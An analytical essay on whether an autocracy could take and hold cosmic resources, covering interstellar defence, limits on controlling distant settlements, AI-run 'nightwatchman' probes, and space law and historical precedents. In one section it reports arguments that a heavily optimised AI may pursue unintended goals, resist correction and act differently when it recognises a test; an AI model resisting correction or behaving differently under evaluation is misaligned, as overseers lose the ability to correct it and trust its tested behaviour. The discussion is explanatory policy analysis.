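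Between neighbouring stars, either the attacker or the defender could have the advantage. An attacker would have to predict a target's movements about a decade ahead, which makes small moving habitats harder to hit but hardly protects a swarm. If a habitat near the closest star changed its speed by one metre per second, about 120 shots from a one-kilometre laser could still cover every position it might have reached.

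### What an autocracy could keep

If an attacker has to spend $k$ times as much as the defender to win, and all the other powers attack together, the smallest share that can hold out is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + k}$$

If attackers need five times the resources of defenders, as the researcher guesses, any power with more than about 17% of all resources could hold out against everyone else. If they need 20 times as much, the threshold is about 5%. An autocracy with 30% would be safe as long as attackers needed at least 2.4 times as much as defenders. This assumes that it can use all its resources for defence, which would be hard if they were spread over many stars.

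Strong defence would also protect an autocracy's rivals. If an attacker needed five times the defender's resources to win, an autocracy with 80% of all resources couldn't conquer democracies with the other 20%, but one with 90% could conquer democracies with the other 10%. Strong defence would therefore stop an autocracy with 30% from conquering nearly everything, but it would also stop democracies from liberating the people who lived under that autocracy.

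A weaker defensive advantage would mainly hurt the poorer side. The autocracy might be able to defend itself at first but lose that ability if its rivals grew faster within the solar system. It would be safest if it could settle distant galaxies before then, because a rival that later became much stronger at home would have to fight across millions of light-years to take them.

Cosmic expansion will eventually isolate each group of galaxies from the others. A regime that still controlled a group by then would no longer need to defend it against rivals in other groups.

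Strong defence would also make treaties harder to enforce after settlement. If the democracies let the autocracy have 20% of the galaxies on condition that it didn't create beings that suffer, they might have no way to punish it for breaking its promise a million years later. They would need to get it to build the condition into its probes before launch, while they could still inspect the probes and had some power to refuse.

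## Whether an autocracy would expand, and stay one power, across light-years

An autocracy could do very little if one of its own settlements, millions of light-years away, stopped obeying. A ruler who foresaw this might decide not to found settlements at all, in which case the autocracy would get almost none of the universe, however well it did in the solar system.

### Why a ruler might expand, or not

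A power with a large share of the Sun's output could send probes using little of it, so its ruler wouldn't need a very strong reason to do so. The best reason is probably fear of rivals. Going by Sandberg's estimate of the usable material in nearby space, the region within 100 light-years holds about 17,000 solar systems' worth. If rivals settled all of it while the autocracy stayed home with 30% of the Sun, they would have about 56,000 times its resources. Even if attackers had to use 20 times as many resources as defenders, the autocracy couldn't hold out against them.

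A ruler might also expand for ideological reasons, to spread the regime's way of life or to keep billions of galaxies away from democracies. Or the ruler might want to stop people from leaving. *Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) suggests that a powerful group could expand in all directions to claim the places where others might flee.

However, life at home would be very comfortable. If an autocracy of 1.6 billion people had 30% of the Sun's output, each person's share would be several thousand times the power that all of humanity uses now. A ruler who mainly wants luxury and safety would gain little from the Andromeda galaxy, and would wait at least 5 million years for a report from any probe sent there.

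The more serious reason to stay is fear of the settlers. Hanson argues in *Our Likely Future Filter* that if fairly free expeditions leave for other stars, their descendants could become very strange and powerful, and Earth may later have to fight them for control of Earth. A government could try to restrict expeditions permanently, but he thinks this would be "crazy hard". He expects a stable world government would more likely stop anyone from leaving, and he considers this the biggest remaining obstacle to interstellar settlement.

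Hanson has a world government in mind. A regional autocracy can keep its own people at home but not its rivals' people, so a ban on settlement would leave it facing the democracies' descendants instead of its own. The autocracy would be worse off unless the democracies agreed to stay home too. One of Hanson's readers doubted that any government could block settlement for half a billion years, which is a good objection to a permanent ban. But an autocracy with rivals could lose nearly everything by staying home for even a few decades.

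### Bringing the resources home

A government that distrusts settlers could send machines that only collect energy and material and ship them back. It would then keep direct control over how people used those resources. The machines could copy themselves to reach more stars, but they would have to be unable to found an independent settlement, or reliable enough not to.

Shipping fusion fuel home would either use up most of its energy or take a very long time. Hydrogen releases about 0.7% of its mass as energy when it fuses into helium. Accelerating it to 10% of light speed takes energy equal to 0.5% of its mass, or about 70% of what fusion would release, before counting the energy needed to stop it. From 100 light-years away, the trip would take 1,000 years. At 1% of light speed, acceleration would use less than 1% of the fuel's energy, but the trip would take 10,000 years. The machines could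 beam energy home instead, but the beam from a one-kilometre infrared laser would be 1.2 million kilometres wide when it arrived. They would need a much larger laser, or the government would need a receiver nearly as wide as the Sun.

Cosmic expansion sets a firmer limit, because a craft that has to return, or send anything back, can go only half of the 16.5 billion light-years that Ord gives for a one-way trip. Half the radius gives one-eighth of the volume, so even a perfect harvesting programme could use only about 2.5 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies.

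Harvesting also poses a political problem. Rivals would have no reason to leave poorly guarded collectors alone, but an AI capable of defending a star could probably also rule it. If the government could trust such an AI not to rebel, it could let the AI run a settlement instead of shipping resources home. Harvesting therefore makes most sense for nearby stars, where simple machines might be enough and the government could still supervise them to some extent.

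### What an autocracy would lose by staying home

The table assumes that the autocracy gets 30% of the resources out to the point where it stops expanding, and that its rivals take everything beyond.

| Where the autocracy stops | Its share of all reachable starlight |
|---|---|
| The solar system | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| The edge of the Milky Way | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The farthest galaxies from which anything could return | About 4% |
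| The edge of the reachable universe | 30% |

If the autocracy stays in the solar system, its starting share hardly matters. Holding 90% of the Sun instead of 30% would raise its share of all cosmic resources from 3 × 10⁻²¹ to 9 × 10⁻²¹.

If a cautious ruler chose not to expand, a later one might regret the decision but be unable to reverse it. If rivals' probes already travelled at top speed, a government that changed its mind after 50 years would arrive everywhere 50 years late. Any estimate of the autocracy's share should therefore allow for the chance that it never tries to expand. For example, if it would get 30% of cosmic resources by expanding but there is a 40% chance that it stays home, its expected share is 18%.

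That chance is hard to estimate. Rulers of large states have usually cared what their rivals were doing, and sending a few probes as a precaution would take few resources. But an autocracy's decisions depend more on one person's wishes than a democracy's do, and that person might consider independent settlers a greater threat than foreign ones.

### How far orders reach

An order to a star 100 light-years away takes a century to arrive, and the reply takes another century. If a settlement at distance $L$ disobeys, its government learns about it after $L/c$ years. A force travelling at speed $v$ then needs another $L/v$ years to get there, so the earliest possible punishment comes after

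$$\frac{L}{c} + \frac{L}{v}$$

| Settlement | Time for an order to arrive | Time from disobedience to punishment, at 90% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.25 years | 9 years |
| 100 light-years away | 100 years | 211 years |
| 50,000 light-years away | 50,000 years | 106,000 years |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 5.3 million years |

Slow messages don't necessarily stop a government from ruling. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* notes that for much of history authority travelled at the speed of a person on foot, and that ancient Israelite communities relied on runners to carry laws and warnings. But an army could follow the runner, and the province would be about as strong when the army arrived as it had been when the runner left.

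A settlement that rebelled around another star could grow much stronger before a force from the government could arrive. If it needed 40 years to surround its star with collectors, a settlement 100 light-years away could rebel on the day it landed and have the star's full output for about 170 years before that force reached it. If defence is easier than attack, the force would then lose. The government could order loyal settlements nearby to attack the rebels, but these neighbours would probably prefer to stay out of the fight and strengthen their own defences, as Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) says of galaxies in general.

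Light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, so ordinary government should still be possible inside the solar system. The essay *far coordination*, about how distant civilisations might cooperate, suggests that policing might work between planets but not between stars without new ways to coordinate. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, treats light-speed delays as physical limits on any state's authority over other star systems. The nearest stars are a borderline case. Punishment would take nine years to arrive, but a settlement might still fear it if its industry doubled only every few years.

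### Settlers who run away

People might also leave without permission. Armstrong and colleagues consider what happens when a government chases criminals through space or tries to restrain a weaker group. They assume that people can keep expanding their manufacturing as they find new resources, and can copy natural processes, including some mental ones. On those assumptions, a group of any reasonable size could fairly easily escape or expand. It would probably either flee at a large fraction of light speed or claim as much as it could.

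In a solar system full of industry, a group could easily get the energy to escape. A group with a millionth of the Sun's output would need less than three seconds of that power to launch one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-ton fission probes, even if the launcher wasted half of it. To prevent escapes, the government would have to watch every large launcher all the time.

Catching the fugitives would be harder than stopping the launch. If they leave at speed $v_1$ and the police follow $d$ years later at a higher speed $v_2$, the police catch up at a distance of

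$$L = \frac{d}{1/v_1 - 1/v_2}$$

Suppose the fugitives travel at 90% of light speed and the police leave ten years later at 95%. The police catch up only after 171 light-years. If the fugitives stop at a star 50 light-years away, they have about seven years to prepare before the police arrive, during which machines that double in number every year would multiply 128-fold. This example also assumes that the police know which star to head for, out of about 2,000 within 50 light-years.

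An autocracy could make escape pointless by settling every star first, but not if rivals hold the other 70% of space, because dissidents could go there instead. Democracies might even welcome them, as Western countries welcomed defectors during the Cold War. So a regional autocracy has less reason than a world government to expand in order to trap its own people, unless its ruler thinks blocking most of the escape routes is worthwhile.

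### Why a despotic settlement might not be loyal

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has written a series of papers about why people might struggle to stay free in space. In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty*, he argues that a deadly environment would require much stricter safety rules than those on Earth. People would depend heavily on each other to survive, which would give those in charge powerful ways to control them. The things that make tyranny harder on Earth would be weaker or missing. Even laws to protect freedom might have to be so extensive that they became oppressive.

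In *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State*, Cockell (2009) adds that people who grew up in confined settlements might have a narrower idea of liberty, and that freedom would then need many institutions that encouraged competition. In his *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny*, he argues that the vastness of space would encourage settlements to become isolated and self-sufficient.

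Other researchers disagree about how likely despotic settlements are. *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (2026) describes a debate in which Wójtowicz and Szocik think direct democracy and technocracy are more likely on Mars than corporate or military autocracy. Waller replies that the first permanent settlements will almost inevitably be authoritarian in practice. In *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance*, he looks at past small colonial settlements to work out which kind of authoritarian rule is most likely, and suggests that companies and states may govern together.

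Cockell's argument gives us more reason to expect many separate tyrannies than one large one. Someone who controls a settlement's air can use that control against the capital as easily as on the capital's behalf. A local despot can also break away more easily if the settlement is isolated and self-sufficient, because the capital has nothing to withhold.

It also applies mainly to people with bodies. The early interstellar settlements in Armstrong and Sandberg's model are AI-run machines that need no air. If the inhabitants were digital people, whoever ran the computers would have even more power over them, but again, that controller could be anyone.

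Democracies would also struggle to stay united across light-years, and some think they should plan for it. *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford 2022) considers the political scientist Daniel Deudney's warning that space expansion could lead to totalitarian rule, and proposes federal institutions as a remedy. A federation seems workable across the solar system. Across light-years its courts would be too slow, but its members might not mind governing themselves, while an autocrat would probably object to distant settlements doing so.

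### Sending the government with the probe

A ruler can't supervise distant settlements, but could send a supervisor along. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in their work on lock-in, explain how AI might make this possible. A government would give an AI its goals and protect them as in MacAskill's treaty scheme, with stored copies and checks against a restarted original. It would also correct any copying errors.

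Error correction is the easiest part. Suppose the AI takes up 10 trillion bits, and each stored bit has one chance in a million of flipping by accident every year. A single copy would pick up about 10 million errors a year. Now suppose the settlement keeps 11 copies and resets every bit once a year to match the majority. A bit is lost only if at least six of the copies flip it in the same year, so the expected number of lost bits over 10 billion years is about

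$$10^{13} \times 10^{10} \times \binom{11}{6} \times \left(10^{-6}\right)^6 \approx 5 \times 10^{-11}$$

That is one chance in 20 billion of losing even a single bit. The numbers are invented and assume that copies fail independently, but more copies would make up for worse hardware. Accidental decay is therefore a very weak reason to think a regime's goals would fade.

The AI would also need enough power to enforce those goals. Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", an idea it takes from the space supplement to the *AI 2040* scenario. The nightwatchman would always be strong enough to overrule anyone in the settlement. It would monitor large industrial sites and the building of new AIs, and block any outgoing probe that didn't carry a copy of itself. It would act before a serious violation happened, because punishment from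 outside would come too late.

Forethought wants the nightwatchman to enforce only a short list of rules, such as respect for property and bans on astronomical suffering and on destroying the universe. Otherwise each settlement would govern itself. But an autocracy could use the same machinery to enforce obedience in everything. Forethought's essay on path-dependence imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime might last indefinitely, and its officials wouldn't need orders from Moscow to know what Stalin wanted.

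A regime run by copies of its ruler might still split. If the ruler wants *this particular person* to be in charge, each copy could think that it is that person, and copies of someone who never shared power might become rivals. The ruler would do better to send AIs that want the regime to succeed and don't care which of them runs it.

In Hanson's 1998 model, selection leaves only the fastest settlers at the frontier, which is a different reason to doubt that founders' goals would survive. But selection needs variation, and exact copying removes most of it. If probes went directly from the solar system to each galaxy, settling them all would take only two or three generations of copying, so variants would have few chances to appear and spread. Selection would matter much more if dust forced settlers to make thousands of short hops.

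### What exact copying can't fix

Copying an AI preserves its goals, which may not be the ones its developers intended. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that unintended goals are the expected result when developers optimise a capable AI very hard. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Here the measure is the goal the developers specify, which will differ at least slightly from what they want. With enough optimisation the difference becomes harmful, and nobody can tell in advance how much is enough. The AI might then resist correction, or even act in advance to prevent it. Researchers have already observed early signs of such behaviour in experiments, according to the paper.

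The argument is mostly theoretical. A civilisation that could launch interstellar probes would presumably understand AI much better than anyone did in 2026, but it would need to. Forethought accepted in August 2026 that nobody could yet make the perfectly reliable system its nightwatchman requires. It hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will eventually make this possible, and says it would probably oppose its own proposal if they couldn't. Verified software would be a large change from current AI, whose developers mostly have to judge its goals from its behaviour, which may mislead them if it recognises a test.

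A race would make this worse. If both powers' probes travelled at top speed and launching took only hours, a ruler who spent ten more years testing the AI would lose nearly every contested galaxy to a rival who didn't. So an autocracy might have to choose between launching an AI it didn't fully trust and getting very little. Thorough testing would be easier if launching took centuries, or if the powers had agreed on who got which galaxies.

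Using several designs would spread the risk. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it disloyal. With a single design, the autocracy has a 1% chance of losing everything. With 100 independent designs, each in charge of 1% of its territory, it has a 63% chance of losing some territory but almost no chance of losing most of it. Forethought worries about this kind of diversity because a single flawed nightwatchman might let someone destroy the universe. A ruler who only wanted to keep most of the territory could accept losing a few per cent, so diversity should suit an autocracy better than Forethought's purpose.

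Even correctly stored goals need interpreting. An AI told to protect "the nation" would have to decide whether digital people belonged to it, and two settlements might reach different conclusions after facing different problems. Restarting the original AI to check the others would be of limited help, because it would have to learn about events since its launch from the AIs it was checking. Settlements could share their decisions to try to stay consistent, but messages might take tens of thousands of years within a galaxy and much longer between distant galaxies.

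The hardest choice is whether the AIs should accept new orders. If they do, the government can correct its mistakes, but anyone who seizes the capital or steals its codes can command every settlement. The democracies could gain more from one successful hack than from millions of years of war. If the AIs refuse new orders, neither a coup on Earth nor the ruler who sent them can change what they do. The government could require several separate authorities to approve each change, but an autocrat might dislike sharing power this way.

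Finnveden and colleagues expect AI-run institutions to be very stable against everything except worldwide catastrophes and the actions of intelligent opponents. A world government might have no such opponents, but a regional autocracy would start with at least one that was technologically advanced and well informed about how the autocracy's AIs worked.

### Whose galaxies they would be

Suppose an autocracy founds settlements in 6 billion galaxies, 30% of those reachable, and the settlements in 4 billion of them keep its goals. It could send an order and get a reply within 200 years only in a small part of the Milky Way. Its share of the reachable galaxies is therefore 30% if control means having founded the settlements, 20% if the settlements must also keep its goals, and practically zero if they must be able to answer its orders within 200 years.

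A ruler who cares about personal power should use the strictest measure. Intergalactic settlement is nearly worthless on that measure, so staying near home makes more sense than the earlier table suggests. A ruler who wants the universe to be run in a certain way should count the 20%, since a galaxy can follow the regime's laws without taking orders from it. The democracies should probably count it too, because an AI in each of 4 billion galaxies might still enforce the dictator's wishes after the dictator on Earth had lost touch with them.

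The democracies' settlements would also become independent, so independence alone doesn't favour either side. If a third of their settlements abandoned the founders' goals as well, the autocracy would still have 30% of the galaxies that kept to either side's goals. But democracies might let their settlers choose new goals, and some could choose despotism. A lasting autocratic programme could then be the largest single bloc, with 20% of all the galaxies, even though it began with less than half as much as its rivals.

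Cosmic expansion will eventually cut off everything outside the Local Group. After that, no government here, autocratic or not, will be able to send new instructions to its settlements there.

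## What space law says about claims, and whether it would bind

Once a probe is millions of light-years away, no court can stop it, so a law on who gets which galaxies would have to constrain governments before they launch. The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. More than 110 states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China, but its drafters were mostly thinking about the Moon. In his Forethought essay on improving the future, MacAskill points out that the treaty repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the rest of the solar system were an afterthought.

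### What the treaties and national laws allow

The United Nations (2002) has published the text of all the space treaties in one volume. Four articles of the Outer Space Treaty matter most for claims:

- Article I: every state is free to explore and use outer space and to go anywhere on other celestial bodies, but it must do so for the benefit of all countries.
- Article II: no state may appropriate any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". This is the rule of *non-appropriation*.
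- Article VI: each government is responsible for what its companies do in space, and must authorise and continually supervise them.
- Article VIII: a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it has launched and registered, and their owners still own them wherever they go.

A government can therefore own a mining machine on an asteroid but not the asteroid. The treaty has no rule about who owns the metal the machine digs out, and later agreements and laws deal with this gap in different ways.

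| Agreement or law | Who has to obey it | Who owns extracted material |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | More than 110 states | No rule |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | 17 states | Left to a future international system |
| US space resources law (2015) | American citizens and companies | Whoever obtains it |
| Luxembourg's law (2017) | Companies that Luxembourg authorises | The company |
| Artemis Accords (2020) | Nobody, legally | No rule, but extraction isn't automatically appropriation |

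The Moon Agreement is the strictest of these. It covers every body in the solar system except the Earth, and Article 11 makes their resources "the common heritage of mankind". Nobody may own resources "in place", though this leaves open who owns them once someone digs them up. Members promised to set up an international system to govern mining when mining was about to become feasible. The system would share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had helped with exploration. But the US, Russia and China never joined, and Saudi Arabia left in 2024.

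The American law allows citizens to own and sell whatever they obtain from an asteroid, as long as this is consistent with US international obligations. Congress added that the US was not claiming sovereignty over anything. Luxembourg's law begins by saying that people can own space resources. A company needs the government's permission and an office in Luxembourg, but its owners can come from anywhere. Japan and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws.

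The Artemis Accords are principles for civil space exploration that the US drew up with seven other countries and that dozens more have since signed. They provide for "safety zones" around operations, which others should approach only after giving notice and coordinating. The zones are supposed to be temporary, reasonable in size and consistent with free access.

Supporters of private ownership often compare space to the high seas, where no state owns the water but a crew owns the fish it catches. The comparison fits the treaty's wording fairly well, but asteroids, unlike fish stocks, don't replenish.

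### Where negotiations stood in late 2026

A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) has been trying to agree on principles for space resources. It has a five-year work plan and hopes to reach consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space* transcript of a meeting on 21 April 2026. Its chair, the law professor Steven Freeland, circulated a consolidated draft in September, and delegates held the first of six planned meetings on the 24th. The principles wouldn't be binding, but Ünüvar thinks they could become the foundations of international law on space resources (*Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, 2026).

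A non-binding declaration about space has become treaty law before. In 1963 the UN General Assembly declared that no state could appropriate outer space, and less than four years later governments put almost the same words into the Outer Space Treaty. But neither superpower could have settled anything in space at the time, so neither gave up much by agreeing.

Agreement is harder to reach now. COPUOS makes every decision by consensus and has 110 member states. In *COPUOS at a turning point* (2026), Martinez reports that the committee's June session ended without an agreed report, which left the committee and its subcommittees without an agreed agenda for 2027. Delegates also couldn't agree on a term for poorer countries. The US wanted to replace "developing countries" with "countries in special situations", but China and others objected.

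The United Nations' *Outer Space* transcript of a meeting on 17 April 2026 gives the main positions on ownership:

- The US said that Article II doesn't stop states or companies from owning resources they have removed from a celestial body. It called discussions about sharing the benefits counterproductive before anyone had extracted resources on a large scale.
- Russia objected to national laws that legalise the appropriation of extracted minerals, and to security zones around mining sites. It wanted international monitoring.
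- China said it had proposed new wording to balance the freedom to use resources with non-appropriation. It also wanted benefit-sharing and suggested exploring a system for registering operations.
- Canada said that national mining laws are no breach of the treaty, because Article VI requires governments to regulate their companies.
- Colombia warned that those with the greatest capacity could end up appropriating resources in practice.

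China's own statement was milder than Russia's. China didn't condemn private ownership in it, though it endorsed a joint statement in which developing countries expressed concern about national mining laws. Both positions make sense for powers that expect American companies to mine first, so they are weak evidence of what either government would say if its own companies were ahead.

An earlier draft from July 2025, Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, put both safety zones and the American view of extraction in a separate list of ideas that lacked a common understanding. That October, Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* still described the wording on extraction as lacking one.

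### Mining an asteroid

Suppose a company sends 1,000 tonnes of self-copying machinery to an asteroid 500 metres across, which weighs about 130 million tonnes. Nobody is allowed to own the asteroid itself, but under American law the company owns whatever it digs up. After about 17 doublings, its machines could have used up the whole asteroid, and the company would own all of the material.

A safety zone could have a similar effect much sooner. If it stretched one kilometre from the mine in every direction, it would cover the entire asteroid. A rival could insist on its right of access under Article I, but the company could reply that a second mine would interfere with its work. Article IX requires governments to consult one another before doing anything likely to cause harmful interference, but they don't have to agree, and the treaty provides no court to decide who is right.

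If ownership comes from removal, the law in effect gives resources to whoever extracts them first, subject to some procedural requirements. Russia's position would prevent this in principle, but Russia hasn't explained how anyone could use a resource that nobody may own.

Self-copying machines raise a further problem, because Article VIII covers launched objects. A machine built on an asteroid from local iron was never launched, so it is unclear whether any state has jurisdiction over it or has to register it. Freeland and Ahmed list the registration of objects made from space resources as something governments might work out later. If space industry becomes mostly self-copying, nearly all of it would have this unclear legal status.

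### Filling the best orbits around the Sun

The researcher who argued that one power could take the Sun also says that building a Dyson swarm to do so is completely legal at present, because every stage has a precedent. NASA's Parker Solar Probe already collects sunlight in orbit around the Sun, and nobody has objected. American law allows asteroid mining, and Japan and the US have brought back asteroid samples and kept them without much complaint.

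Space law appears to let a country start building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. No treaty limits the number of collectors, and using sunlight looks like an ordinary case of the freedom to use outer space under Article I of the Outer Space Treaty. The country would keep ownership of its collectors under Article VIII.

These precedents make a much weaker case for finishing a swarm than for starting one. The Parker probe's panels cover a couple of square metres, while a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would cover about 4 × 10²² square metres. The probe left the Sun free for everyone else, so nobody objected to it. A power that filled all the best orbits would be excluding other states by "use or occupation", which is close to what Article II forbids. The asteroid samples are weak precedents too, since they weighed grams and were collected for science, which even the Moon Agreement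 lets its members do.

It is hard to say when a swarm of solar collectors would become illegal. A country that captured 1% of the Sun's light and left the rest for everyone else could reasonably deny that it had appropriated anything, yet it would have vastly more energy than anyone on Earth. So a rule against shutting others out might not stop one power from dominating them.

Other parts of the treaty fit a swarm badly. States may ask to visit each other's installations on celestial bodies and may not build military bases there, but neither rule covers installations in free orbit. Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction are illegal anywhere in space, though governments could argue for years about whether a large enough power beam counts as one. Shading another country's satellites would be harmful interference under Article IX, but the article's duty to consult wouldn't clearly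 apply to shading that country's farms, because it concerns interference with activities in space. A country whose farms were shaded would have to rely on general international law against harming other states.

The July 2025 draft of the new principles defines space resources to exclude satellite orbits and solar energy, but the definition is still in brackets, meaning it has not been agreed. Russia wants to include both. If the narrower definition prevails, the principles would apply to the iron in a swarm of solar collectors but not to the orbits the collectors occupy or the sunlight they capture.

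One proposal in the draft would have states avoid "the destruction of a celestial body in which space resources are located", which would matter a great deal to anyone planning to dismantle Mercury. This proposal was also on the list of those without a common understanding, and a builder could comply by taking most, but not all, of the material from each of many asteroids.

### Sending probes to another star

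The Outer Space Treaty applies throughout outer space, so it bars states from claiming sovereignty over a planet in Andromeda just as it does over the Moon. The Moon Agreement, which requires its parties to share the benefits of mining, applies only within the solar system. A power that accepted both treaties would have to share the benefits of mining Mars, but not those of mining a planet around another star.

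A government can legally launch an interstellar probe without anyone's permission. It is supposed to tell the UN, the public and scientists about the mission as far as is "feasible and practicable", and to consult other governments if it expects harmful interference.

A company's probe is harder to justify, because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires governments to continually supervise private activities in space. Even if the probe were only at the nearest star, a regulator would wait eight and a half years for a reply to a question. On a strict reading, no government could supervise a probe at that distance, so none should authorise one. A government's own probe would avoid this problem, which might give state programmes a small legal advantage over private ones.

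On arrival, the probe could start turning local rock into machines. Under the American reading, this would be lawful use of removed material, and the probe could continue until nothing was left. The probe's government could also gain the territory indirectly. Article II restricts only the states that have joined the treaty, so a settlement that declared independence could say it had never joined and claim the whole star. A ruler who cared only that the settlement kept the regime's goals might be satisfied with that outcome.

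Any party can also leave the treaty by giving one year's notice. If a power needed only hours of the Sun's output to launch all its probes, it could give notice, spend the year preparing, and launch on the day its withdrawal took effect. Its rivals would have a year's warning. But if industry were doubling every month, few governments that wanted to leave would wait that long. They could more easily stay in the treaty and insist that they were using space, not appropriating it.

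### How rules for unclaimed places have fared

Governments have often made rules for places that none of them yet controlled. Four cases are especially close to the present one.

At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers, the Ottoman Empire and the US agreed on rules for new claims on the coasts of Africa. No Africans took part. A state that took a stretch of coast had to notify the others and maintain enough authority there to protect existing rights, a requirement called effective occupation. The rule didn't formally cover the interior, and the conference didn't draw most of Africa's borders. But the powers kept claiming land, and the share of Africa under European control grew from about a tenth in 1870 to about nine-tenths by 1914.

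In the partition of Africa, European powers competed for land, minerals and the labour of millions of people who had no say. Britain and France gained most. In 1890 Britain threatened Portugal over a belt of land between Angola and Mozambique, arguing that Portugal had never effectively occupied it. Portugal had the older claim but was the weaker state, and it gave way. Yet the shares were far from proportional to power. Germany started late and got much less than France, although its economy was larger. Portugal kept colonies more than twenty times its own size, and the Belgian king acquired one more than seventy times the size of Belgium, partly because the great powers preferred a weak neighbour to a strong one. A regional autocracy with 30% of world output would be too strong to benefit from that preference.

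The conference also promised free trade in the Congo basin. Once rubber became valuable, the Belgian king's government created monopolies there anyway. The rules helped European governments avoid fighting each other over Africa for a while, but did little to stop them from taking it.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 worked much better. Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlapped. The US and the Soviet Union recognised none of them and reserved the right to make their own. Under Article IV, no country had to give up its claim, but none could make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Nothing a country did while the treaty was in force could strengthen or weaken its claim. This let the superpowers work anywhere in Antarctica while the claimants kept their claims on paper.

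When the Antarctic Treaty was signed in 1959, the main stakes were science, prestige and military access. As interest in minerals grew, governments negotiated a convention in 1988 that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the treaty's members agreed to ban mining instead. The treaty therefore survived some increase in the expected value of Antarctica's minerals, but nobody has yet found a deposit there worth the high cost of extraction. From 2048 it will be easier to call for a review of the ban.

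A space treaty with a freeze on claims like the Antarctic Treaty's would remove one reason to race, since a machine that arrived during the freeze would give its owner no legal claim. But a solar collector, unlike an Antarctic base, can make its owner much stronger without any recognised right to its orbit, because the power it produces can be used to build more collectors.

The deep seabed rules are the closest model for the Moon Agreement. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, minerals beyond national waters are also the common heritage of mankind. To mine them, a company from a rich country had to survey two sites of equal estimated value and give up one, which an international authority would reserve for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise. Companies also had to share technology and accept limits on production.

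The US refused to sign the treaty, and most other industrial countries stayed out. In 1994, before anyone had mined the seabed commercially, governments rewrote the seabed mining rules. They dropped the production limits and compulsory technology transfer, and guaranteed the world's largest economy a seat on the authority's council if it joined. The industrial countries gained most, though developing countries kept the reserved sites. The US still hasn't joined. In April 2025, with demand for battery metals rising, President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, and a company applied within a week. The strongest country had obtained weaker rules and was now preparing to act outside them, while China, an autocratic rival, defended the treaty and said the American plan would violate international law.

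Countries have already competed over satellite positions. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above the same spot, which is ideal for communications. Countries register positions and radio frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and those that file first generally have priority. This favoured the US, the Soviet Union and other early users. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries, including Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, responded with the Bogotá Declaration, which claimed sovereignty over the parts of the orbit above them. Other states rejected the claim as contrary to the Outer Space Treaty.

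The equatorial countries never got sovereignty, but in the 1980s governments agreed to guarantee every country at least one orbital position for certain frequencies, which benefited poorer countries. They also made unused filings lapse after some years. With these changes, the first-come system has lasted while satellites have become a business worth many billions of dollars a year.

The international system for assigning satellite frequencies and orbital positions has probably lasted because a country that breaks its rules hurts itself. If two satellites broadcast on the same frequency from the same place, neither works properly. But a solar collector that shades another one farther from the Sun still works perfectly, so the owner of the outer collector would have to make the other side stop.

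Strong states kept these rules when doing so required little sacrifice or when breaking them would have disrupted their own operations. When the prize grew, they used the rules to confirm their gains, had them rewritten, or went around them. Four cases can't establish a general rule, and all the prizes were small compared with cosmic resources. No country could have used satellite slots or seabed metals to outgrow the rest of the world combined. Africa was far more valuable, and the rules restrained strong states least there.

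### Whether the law would survive transformative AI

One reason to expect governments to ignore the law is how much they could gain by breaking it. A state that broke the seabed rules might gain a few billion dollars a year, while one that broke the Outer Space Treaty could gain most of the Sun's output and might soon be too strong for anyone to punish.

Diplomacy is also much slower than the growth that AI might bring. The UN working group has a five-year plan to produce non-binding principles. If self-copying industry doubled every month and heat didn't slow it down, 1,000 tonnes of machinery could grow to the mass of Mercury in less than five years. Amending the treaty wouldn't bind an unwilling power either, because an amendment applies only to states that accept it.

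No government has claimed the Moon since the Outer Space Treaty was signed in 1967, but none could have made much use of the Moon anyway. The lack of claims is therefore poor evidence that the treaty would hold once a claim was valuable.

A law can still be useful even if nobody can enforce it in court. Rivals who see a large mine on an asteroid may not know whether to worry, or may disagree about whether to respond. If every operator had to register its machines and stay below a fixed limit, an unregistered mine, or one above the limit, would be a clear warning. If industry were doubling every month, rivals who got even a few months' extra notice would face a much smaller operation.

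Early rules can also shape later bargaining. MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay that norms for small-scale uses of space should be ones that would still work well at a large scale, and that public discussion now could set the defaults for later negotiations. The 2015 American law may already have set a default that would not work well at a large scale. Other countries copied its approach to ownership, and investors have put money into mining companies on that basis, though none of these companies has sold any asteroid metal. They would now oppose a government that tried to reverse the law.

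The argument about warnings is good, but it supports a kind of law that doesn't yet exist. Current rules forbid claims of sovereignty, which an ambitious power doesn't need to make. They don't limit collectors or require permission for interstellar probes, and they leave the ownership of extracted material in dispute. A power could take most of the solar system and sincerely maintain that it had broken no rule, and its rivals might still be debating whether it was right several doublings later.

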